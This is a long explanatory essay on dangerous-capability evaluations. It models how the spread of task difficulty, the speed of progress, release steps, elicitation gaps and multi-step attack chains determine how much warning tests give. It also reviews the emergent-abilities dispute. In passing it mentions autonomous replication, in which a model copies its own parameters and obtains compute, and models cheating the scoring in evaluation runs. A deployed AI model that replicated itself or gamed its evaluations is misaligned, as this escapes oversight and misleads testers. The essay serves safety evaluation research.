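# How Difficulty Is Spread Across Dangerous AI Tasks and How Much Warning It Gives

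## How the spread of task difficulty sets the amount of warning

AI developers and governments test new models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could do serious harm if someone misused the model or it acted outside human control. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes the aim of such tests as finding out what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish, or in some cases can accomplish itself. The tests also work as a warning system. If models start to succeed at the easier parts of hacking a company a year or two before they can do the whole job, developers have that time to build safeguards and governments have it to write rules. They have little time for either if the easier parts and the whole job come within reach in the same few months. The amount of warning depends largely on how much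 the tasks that make up an ability differ in difficulty, and on how fast models improve.

Cyberoffense covers finding flaws in software, turning a flaw into a working attack (an exploit), and moving through a network to reach the attacker's target. Help with biological weapons means knowledge and practical advice that would let someone produce a dangerous pathogen when they could not have done so alone. Researchers measure this help as uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy its own parameters to another computer, obtain the computing power it needs, and keep running without help. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists cyber, biological and autonomy capabilities among those that testers should assess, and says that current tests are not sufficient to rule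 out a given harmful capability.

Each of these abilities consists of many tasks. A break-in may require reading unfamiliar code, guessing a password, writing an exploit and hiding the traces. A model may be able to do one of these long before another.

### From one task to a whole benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it solves. Placing all models on a single scale of ability, the capability axis, helps us reason about which tasks models will solve next. The scale can be the computing power used in training, an index fitted to many benchmarks at once, or the length of task a model can finish. Task length is the easiest to picture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of a research non-profit in Berkeley, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task,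 measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. Distance on this axis is measured in doublings, so a model with a two-hour horizon is one doubling above a model with a one-hour horizon.

Every task has a threshold, the point on the axis at which a model solves it half the time. It also has a slope, which expresses how quickly success goes from near 0% to near 100% as capability passes the threshold. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the standard mathematics for this comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. For a model of capability C and a task i with threshold dᵢ, the formula is

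chance of solving task i = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − dᵢ)))

where a is the slope. When C equals dᵢ the exponential is 1 and the chance is one half. The chance is 10% at a distance of 2.2/a below the threshold and 90% at 2.2/a above it, so the whole transition takes 4.4/a. With a slope of 4 per doubling, a task goes from mostly failed to mostly solved in little more than one doubling. With a slope of 0.7 it takes over six.

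The benchmark score is the average of these chances over all n tasks:

score(C) = (1/n) × Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − dᵢ)))

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a distribution over difficulty, in which each question adds the same weight at its own difficulty level.

Suppose now that the slopes are steep. Each task flips from failed to solved as C passes its threshold, and the average turns into a count, the share of tasks whose thresholds lie below C. Statisticians call that share the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. Its growth over time follows directly:

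rise in score per month = (density of thresholds at C) × (progress along the axis per month)

Even when models improve at a perfectly steady rate, the share of tasks they solve rises quickly where many thresholds lie close together, slowly where they lie far apart, and not at all where there are none. A domain's spread is how widely its thresholds are scattered along the axis. A small spread produces a burst, in which a large share of the tasks goes from mostly failed to mostly solved within one or two generations of models.

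Suppose the same models are tested in two domains, and their capability advances by one doubling every four months. This is close to the rate in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), where the horizon doubles every 131 days for models released since 2023. (For models released since 2024, the figure is 89 days.) Suppose also that the thresholds in each domain follow a normal distribution, which has 2.56 standard deviations between its 10th and 90th percentiles. If the standard deviation is 0.5 doublings, the score climbs from 10% to 90% over 1.28 doublings, which takes about 5 months. If it is 2.5 doublings, the same climb covers 6.4 doublings and takes about 26 months. At the midpoint, the score rises by 20 percentage points a month in the narrow domain and 4 in the wide one.

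Real slopes are finite, and a shallow slope widens the rise as a large spread does. To a good approximation, the two combine like independent errors, so the effective standard deviation is √(spread² + (1.81/a)²), where a is the slope. With a slope of 4 per doubling, the narrow domain's 5 months become about 7, and the wide domain's 26 months hardly change.

Repeated runs can separate the two causes, which a score alone cannot do. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a group. If all the tasks had the same threshold and a shallow slope, the model would solve each one about half the time. If the slopes were steep and the thresholds scattered, it would always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest. METR looked at tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, using a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on roughly a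 third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians, in which 83% of the groups of repeated runs in the whole data set were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Most of the variation on these tasks thus comes from differences between tasks, which are considerable even among tasks that take a person about equally long.

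When difficulty thresholds vary widely between tasks, the early signs are particular tasks that models solve reliably while they still fail at others. When success rates rise slowly as models improve, the first sign is an occasional success at the dangerous task itself, long before models can do it reliably. But an attacker who can try many times does not need reliability, so in that case the sign and the danger may come together.

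METR's data also suggest how wide a real domain is. Toby Ord pointed out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes, a factor of four, or two doublings. On a logistic curve, that puts the 10% and 90% horizons about 6.3 doublings apart. If later models keep the same slope and the horizon doubles every four months, success on software tasks of any given length should take roughly two years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is close to the wide case above. However, METR's collection of tasks is deliberately mixed, and a dangerous ability may draw on a much more uniform set.

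Doubling the time a task takes a human also adds more difficulty for an AI at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks without assuming that each doubling adds the same amount. Difficulty rose almost steadily over most of the range but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. A set of tasks that run from 2 to 30 minutes spans nearly four doublings, but its thresholds are closer together than that suggests, so models should get through it faster than they would if every doubling added equal difficulty.

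Thresholds also don't have to follow a bell curve. A benchmark may contain many easy tasks and many hard ones with nothing in between, and a model can improve across that gap without its score changing. Sun and colleagues prove that if an improvement is confined to a band of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, then in the worst case no statistical test detects it better than chance, however many times testers repeat the questions. They estimated difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other fields and found that large gaps were common. Adding only three rewritten questions per benchmark reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by between 21% and 39%. A model's score on a test of a dangerous ability can therefore stay flat near zero even when the model has almost reached a dense cluster of thresholds.

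Averaging can also hide jagged progress, so a smooth benchmark curve is no evidence that performance on any one task improved smoothly. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how agents learn from real-world environments, proves that many jagged single-task curves average out to one smooth S-shaped curve when their midpoints and speeds are close together.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds a common index by applying the same logistic formula to whole benchmarks, giving each one difficulty and one slope. The slope then reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks are spread in difficulty. In Epoch AI's version of the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but the expected score takes about 35 index points to rise from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A single index hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did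 better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A developer that trains a model heavily in one domain can improve it there faster than any general index would suggest.

At the top of the curve, a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A saturated benchmark doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds its hardest tasks, so it is useful for warning only if those tasks are almost as hard as the dangerous ones.

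### Releases come in steps

The curves so far treat capability as continuous, but outsiders see only the models that developers release, so they see capability rise in jumps. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. That is an increase of 1.17 doublings. Starting from a score of 10%, a jump of that size would raise the score to about 85% in the narrow domain and about 21% in the wide domain.

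On average, the number of models that land in the middle of a rise equals the width of the rise divided by the size of the step. With steps of 1.17 doublings, that is about one model for the narrow domain and five or six for the wide one. If a single release advances capability by more than the width of the rise, models can go from below 10% to above 90% with none in between. With steps of two doublings, this would happen in the narrow domain about one time in three. The ability would appear absent in one model and nearly complete in the next, even though the thresholds differed and the progress behind the releases was steady. Developers can see more of the rise than outsiders if they test versions of a model during training, since this divides one large step into several small ones.

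Measurement error adds further uncertainty. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a span of 2.1 doublings, which is wider than the narrow domain's entire rise.

### Tasks with many parts

Most dangerous tasks are chains of steps. If all n steps must succeed, and a model completes each with probability p independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p^n. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula to find the number of steps a model can complete in a row at a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p).

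| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0% | 3 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

An improvement from 95% to 99% on single steps looks like the tail end of progress on a benchmark, but it takes a twenty-step task most of the way from occasional to dependable success. Suppose all twenty steps follow the logistic formula with the same threshold and slope a. The chain then succeeds half the time only when each step succeeds 96.6% of the time, which happens 3.3/a beyond the single-step threshold. The chain also improves over a narrower range, going from 10% to 90% success in 3.1/a, compared with 4.4/a for a single step. By the time the chain succeeds 10% of the time, each step already succeeds 89% of the time. A tester who tracks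 only single steps therefore sees little movement on a nearly saturated benchmark while the dangerous task comes within reach.

The delay between the steps and the chain still gives warning, but a steeper slope shortens it. At one doubling every four months, the chain follows its steps after about 13 months if the slope is 1 per doubling, and after about 3 months if it is 4.

This calculation assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. If a model that manages one step of an attack usually manages the others, then twenty steps at 80% each can all succeed far more often than 1% of the time, up to a limit of 80%. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes also succeeds more often than this calculation gives. Other effects make success less likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers and asked them to keep a running sum, so the models had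 the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 turns, partly because models made more mistakes when the text they were reading contained their own earlier mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness, and the best of them in 2025, GPT-5, executed more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for the runner-up.

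A similar dispute concerns METR's tasks. Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of human work, as if every task were a long string of subtasks that must all succeed. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. He withdrew this in 2026, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the data cannot establish a falling rate either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, yields the same curve. Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions, so steps can become harder merely because they belong to a longer task. The power formula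 is therefore best treated as a rough guide to how chains behave, and it can err in either direction.

Steps also differ in difficulty, and then their thresholds matter more than the number of steps. When the slopes are steep, an ability that needs every component arrives once capability passes the highest component's threshold, while an ability with several alternative routes arrives once capability passes the lowest route's threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the engineering terms AND-gate and OR-gate for these structures. In an AND-gate, every phase of an attack must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In an OR-gate, any branch is enough, so the chance of success is one minus the chance that every branch fails. The paper's example of an OR-gate is getting into a network through either a deceptive email or a software flaw. If each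 works 30% of the time, at least one works 51% of the time.

Real attacks combine required steps with alternative routes for completing them. Suppose a model needs to enter a network, spread through it and take out data. Entry has two routes, with thresholds of 3 and 6 doublings above today's models, while spreading has a threshold of 5 and extraction one of 4. The model can enter by the easier route at 3 doublings, but it can't complete the attack until 5, when it can also spread. If a human accomplice does the spreading, the attack becomes possible at 4. For this reason, misuse by a skilled person generally becomes possible before a model can do the same thing alone.

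How much a failed test rules out depends on the structure of the task. If every component is necessary, consistent failure on one is enough to rule out the whole ability for now. But if there are alternative routes, testers have to show failure on all of them, including any they haven't thought of.

A wider spread of component thresholds also gives more warning. If an ability needs ten components with thresholds drawn from a normal distribution, the lowest threshold is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean and the highest is 1.54 above it. In the wide domain, where the standard deviation is 2.5 doublings, the first component therefore appears an average of 7.7 doublings, or 31 months, before the complete ability. In the narrow domain, the gap is 1.5 doublings, or 6 months.

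### From the first sign to the danger threshold

The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or government judges that serious harm becomes possible. Google DeepMind calls this a Critical Capability Level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines it as a level at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels to spot less extreme risks sooner. It defines its cyberattack threshold by outcome, as enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI defines its "High" level by what the model can do. A model reaches it by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice, so the easier of the two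 sets the level. Anthropic had deferred a decision on a cyber threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped the category from its policy without setting one. Anterola and colleagues, who collected these wordings, note that the same model can meet OpenAI's definition but not yet Google DeepMind's. Any estimate of the distance to a danger threshold therefore depends partly on judgement about where the threshold lies.

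Warning time is the time between the first reliable sign of a dangerous ability and the crossing of its danger threshold. Two things shorten the part of it that people can use. Tests understate what a model can do, because results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. That effort includes the wording of the prompts, the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts), the token budget (how much text the model may read and write on one task) and sometimes further training. The difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do with better elicitation is the elicitation gap. And testing takes time. With speed in doublings per month, the usable warning is

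warning = (distance from first sign to danger threshold − elicitation gap) / speed − delay of testing

The elicitation gap is subtracted from the distance to the danger threshold because a model whose tests show the first sign is already that much further along. Suppose the first sign appears 4 doublings before the threshold, the elicitation gap is 1 doubling, and testing takes 2 months. At one doubling every four months, the remaining 3 doublings take 12 months, which leaves 10 months of warning after testing. At one doubling every two months, they take 6 months, which leaves 4. Doubling the speed of progress cuts the warning by more than half because testing still takes 2 months.

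For the ten-component ability, the same gap and delay leave about 25 months of warning in the wide domain and about five days in the narrow one. If progress then speeds up to one doubling every two months, models in the narrow domain pass the danger threshold about a month before the testers finish their report on the first sign.

The formula can also be used to work out how early the first sign must come to give people the time they need. Suppose safeguards take 12 months to build and the danger threshold is a horizon of 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the first sign has to come 4.5 doublings earlier, at a horizon of about 1 hour 45 minutes. If it doubles every two months, the sign has to come 8 doublings earlier, at under 10 minutes. That is hard to achieve, because a model that can do ten-minute hacking tasks gives only weak evidence about whether its successors will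 manage week-long ones. Testing closer to the danger threshold gives more convincing evidence and fewer false alarms, but leaves less time to respond.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that most evaluations use tasks much easier than those a catastrophe would require, so a model's failure is reassuring but its success is hard to interpret. It therefore proposed adding "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through every step of a harmless task as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. A limit eval locates the danger threshold better than an easy test can, but it doesn't provide earlier warning. A developer who wants time as well as certainty also needs tests across the range of difficulty below the threshold.

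Google DeepMind's framework handles the problem with a safety buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades such documents, quotes its provision for "alert thresholds", which are set to flag that a model may reach a danger level before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. In the formula's terms, the buffer has to cover the elicitation gap plus all the progress between one assessment and the next. The framework acknowledges that other actors may put much more effort into elicitation than the company does, and it calls for conservative evaluations. The review still gave it only half marks on this point because it gave no argument that the company's own elicitation matches what attackers would do. The issue is most serious for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Outsiders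 can remove the safeguards and keep improving elicitation for years, and the developer cannot recall the model.

METR estimates that a measurement takes at least one to two weeks. Its staff first choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of tasks. They then run each task in the main set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, and check by hand the runs in which the model may have cheated the scoring. The runs take a day in theory, but equipment breaks and tasks need repair. Queues can add much more time because METR has limited capacity, and it skips some notable models altogether. Two months is a plausible delay for a test that has to be queued, and an optimistic one for a trial with human participants.

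### What a record of failures rules out

A model may be able to do a dangerous task even after a long run of failures. Suppose it fails 300 independent attempts. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%, so the test rules out a success rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.5% would still fail all 300 attempts more than a fifth of the time, and an attacker who let it try 500 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

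Such a miss occurred in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a study of workflows in which agents use tools. The study includes a simulated setting whose success rate was known from theory to be 1 in 70. None of 256 independent runs succeeded, an outcome with a probability of about 2.5%.

The logistic formula converts this limit into time. A success rate of 1% lies 4.6/a below the threshold. With a slope of 4 per doubling, that is 1.15 doublings, so 300 failures show only that the model is more than about four and a half months away from solving the task half the time. With 3,000 failures, the limit would fall to 0.1% and the distance would increase to 1.7 doublings, or 7 months. Where slopes are steep, repeating a hard test adds very little warning, much less than adding easier tasks of the same kind.

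The attempts also have to be independent. Six runs on each of 50 tasks make 300 runs, but repeated runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. If they always did, the 300 runs would provide no more information than 50 attempts and would rule out only rates above about 6%.

Chains raise a further difficulty because testers often start the model at prepared points along the way instead of waiting for it to get there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a spotless record at every milestone implies about an attacker who keeps trying. The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the chance of completing k milestones within B attempts is about B × pᵏ, where p is a small success rate at each milestone. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the chance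 is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!. With four milestones, a success rate of one in a thousand at each and 100 attempts, the chance is about one in ten billion if the agent has to start over and four in a million if it keeps its progress.

In one worked example, a test produces ten failures and no successes at each of four milestones. If failures erase all progress, this result is enough to show with 97.5% confidence that an attacker with up to 169 attempts has less than a 1% chance of completing the attack. If progress survives failure, as it does for an intruder who has planted a way back into a network, the limit is only 10 attempts. Both figures also assume that the agent in the field is never in a better position at any milestone than the one the testers prepared for it, which the test does not check.

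## Sudden skills in early language models and the dispute over them

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers noticed that some skills seemed to be missing from smaller language models and present in larger ones, with little gradual improvement in between. Those models are long out of date, but the dispute over them was the first serious test of whether bursts are real and whether anyone can predict them. Researchers were still producing new evidence on it in 2026.

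### Skills that smaller models lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. They gathered results for several families of models, each made up of models that differ mainly in their number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and therefore in the computing power used to train them. Each model received a few worked examples and then had to answer a new question.

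One test covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero up to 6.7 billion parameters and clearly above zero at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters to score clearly above zero. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

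Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a benchmark of more than 200 tasks contributed by 450 authors. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of its tasks by hand. Performance rose smoothly with model size on 58 of them and jumped from near-random on 67. On another 45, no model did better than chance, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these patterns. Srivastava and colleagues (2022), who introduced BIG-bench in *Beyond the Imitation Game*, found that tasks with gradual improvement commonly relied on knowledge or memory, while those with sudden improvement often had several steps or a brittle scoring rule.

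Some of the suddenness came from the choice of model sizes. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a gap of 3.8 doublings in training compute. DeepMind's Gopher had none between 7 and 280 billion, a gap of 5.4 doublings. A rise spread over five doublings could look like a single jump in such data. The curves compare models of different sizes within a family rather than successive releases, so they don't show how many months of warning anyone would have had.

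The rough timing is known for one task, Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it in 2020, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. In 2022, Google's PaLM succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times the compute. The earlier failures had given no sign that a larger model would soon succeed, and the developers' explanation for them, though reasonable, was misleading.

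Factors other than size also mattered. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A threshold measured in parameters or compute can therefore fall as methods improve, and a later model may have a dangerous skill at a size that seems too small for it today.

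### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the scoring rules created most of these jumps. If a test gives credit only when every digit is right, the answer is a chain of steps that must all succeed, so the score can jump even if accuracy on single digits improves smoothly with model size.

To test this, they collected answers from four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Under all-or-nothing scoring, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they gave the same answers partial credit, based on how many tokens (here, pieces of a number) would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They then returned to all-or-nothing scoring with many more problems, and even the smallest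 model did better than chance. The original tests had been too small to detect rare successes.

They also looked at the BIG-bench abilities that others had labelled emergent. More than 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when they scored the probability itself. They also produced jumps on purpose by changing how they scored image classifiers. The classifiers improved smoothly on single images, but seemed to acquire a sudden ability when success required labelling a whole set correctly.

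Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They tried scoring rules that give partial credit on three tasks, and the jumps remained. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that two of those rules, BLEU and ROUGE, drop steeply when a model makes slightly more errors, which weakens that check. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) provides better evidence that some jumps are real. Wu and Lo scored 56 models by the probability each gave to the right option. Progress on questions in Persian became smooth, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

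Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported the 2023 result under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The heading went well beyond the paper, which says explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice for dangerous abilities. An exploit with one wrong memory address usually crashes the target program instead of taking control of it, and a chemical synthesis that fails at one step may yield nothing useful. An attacker gains little from an answer that is 90% correct unless they can fix the rest. The harm can therefore appear suddenly even if an underlying measure of the ability improves smoothly, though tracking that measure may make the sudden change predictable.

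Even the prediction is harder than the arithmetic example suggests. An addition problem has one correct answer, so a tester can count the wrong digits. A working exploit can take many forms, and an attempt that looks nothing like the tester's solution may be close to working. The tester also has to know how the hidden measure relates to success. Wei and colleagues examined six tasks on which small LaMDA models scored no better than chance. The models' loss, which measures how poorly they predict the correct answer, was already falling on all six tasks as the models grew. That was the first measurable sign of the skills, but the researchers could not use it to predict the size at which scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing models and did not forecast how a new one would perform.

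Finer scoring and larger samples are still the easiest lessons to apply to a frontier model, because they require only access to its answers and a task on which partial success is informative.

### Many abrupt skills in a smooth average

The scoring argument assumes that models improve smoothly underneath. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, started from the opposite assumption. In their model, a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and the network either has a skill or doesn't. It learns them in order of how often they help to predict text. The usefulness of the skill at rank k falls off as a power law:

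share of predictions that use skill k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose each skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever the model uses it. After the first n skills, the loss still above its minimum is what the unlearned skills would have removed:

remaining loss ∝ n^−α

This is a smooth curve of the kind researchers observe when they train larger models, even though every skill arrived abruptly.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial data set of 500 subtasks to check that this can happen. Each subtask required a network to find three relevant bits among 100 and work out whether their sum was odd or even. Some subtasks were much more common than others. As the networks grew, they learned one subtask after another, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly.

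The model implies that a small group of dangerous skills could appear close together, with little warning. For the Pythia models, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083. Suppose an attack requires ten skills that sit next to one another at around rank 10,000. Learning all ten reduces the remaining loss by about 0.083 × 10/10,000, or less than one part in ten thousand, which is too little to notice in the average loss. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as the simplest version of the theory assumes, a network needs only 0.1% more parameters to go from the first of the ten to the last. If the same skills were spread between ranks 1,000 and 100,000, the network would have to grow a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, and the first skills would give ample warning of the rest.

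A skill's rank depends on the training data. If a developer adds a lot of material on software security, the related skills become useful more often and all move forward in the order. A model could then learn them earlier and closer together than past general progress would suggest. In principle, someone who knew how often a skill helps with the training data could estimate when a model will learn it. But nobody has a reliable list of the skills in a frontier model, let alone of how often each one helps.

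The evidence from real language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts when a prediction relies on a single skill, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Predicting each of those tokens may require several skills, or learning may simply be gradual, which they concede could be the simpler explanation. The sharp drops could also have been noise, since there was only one training run at each size.

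### The same model trained many times

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) addressed that gap in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a paper at the ICML machine learning conference. They trained the same models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment they trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes the results split into two clusters, with some networks able to add the longer numbers and others mostly unable to.

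As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. Someone who trained one network per size would probably have seen the skill appear suddenly, or smoothly with a different set of seeds. The split between successful and failed runs remained when the researchers measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. There was also a real minimum depth, since networks with a single layer never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were. But successful runs first appeared at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded.

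The team could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised their last attention layer and output layer, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most versions of the smaller model scored near 0%. At 10%, the versions split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around the guessing level or higher, which the larger model already did at 10%. Raising the share of MMLU data thus had much the same effect as using a larger model, which fits the idea that developers can move a threshold by changing what they train on. The two groups differed mostly in whether a model answered in the multiple-choice format at all, which is a much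 simpler skill than the knowledge MMLU tests.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a network when such a skill appears. The researchers used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a string of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right answer jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. Several attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens a model draws on, took up a new pattern at the same time. When the researchers copied the new patterns of 16 heads into the version saved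 just before the jump, it gained most of the skill. The new patterns explain the jump but give no warning of it, because the two coincide.

These results complicate the idea of a task threshold, because the threshold may shift from one training run to the next even if each trained model has a steep slope. Suppose a model of a certain size has a 30% chance of learning a dangerous skill. Three such models in a row would all lack it about a third of the time, and the fourth might have it even though only the seed had changed. A developer could look for rare early successes by training many small models, but a frontier developer usually has only one full-size run to examine. Nobody has shown how much seeds matter at that scale.

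### Forecasting a jump

Wu and Lo found a pattern that might help testers detect changes hidden by a flat overall score. They divided the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by how poorly smaller models did on them. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved, while performance on the easiest improved, got worse and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out at first, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to improve for the second time. One hard question asked where heat *doesn't* flow. Small models tended to overlook the negation and gave the correct option the lowest probability of the four. A modest improvement in reading can therefore make a model more likely to choose the wrong answer, before further improvement leads it to the right one.

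Wu and Lo's forecasting method fits separate curves to the easy and the hard questions, using only models from before the jump, then extends both curves and averages them. They report that it captured the later rise on three data sets. They tested it on real language models, which most work on this question does not do. But they picked the point of the jump by hand from the full curve, and a tester working in advance would not know where that point was. The method also relies on fixed answer options. An agent trying to break into a network has no such list, so the method would need a different measure of near-success there.

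In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 models to estimate the highest score developers can realistically reach with a given amount of training compute, rather than to predict individual jumps in skill. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the models at every level of compute, then tested it on models released later. On four benchmarks, the share of these later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

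This is the broadest evidence from real models, but Zhang and colleagues checked the curves only at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached. The result shows that a limit can hold for newer models of the same size, but it does not show that anyone can predict what a much larger model will do. Mathematics is also a worrying exception. After initial training, models were already close to the limit on a knowledge-heavy test but far below it in mathematics, where later training added much more. If hacking is more like mathematics than like recalling facts, its limit will also keep moving, and a threshold based on training compute will make models seem safer than they are.

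Developers can also train a current model on the task they are worried about. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, such fine-tuning makes skills appear in less capable models than they otherwise would. If a model can write working exploits after a little extra training, a somewhat stronger successor may be able to do so without it. A frontier developer could run this test today because it doesn't require many seeds or any knowledge of what happens inside the model. The developer would still have to work out how far ahead the successor is.

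The most precise forecasts come from the smallest models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained two-layer networks on an artificial language and tried to predict when each would learn induction, the skill of continuing a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. Induction has a known precursor, an attention head that attends to the previous token. In 30 runs that differed only in their random seeds, the precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before the skill, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it in new settings. The skill appeared within the predicted interval in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 out of 10 with a new language.

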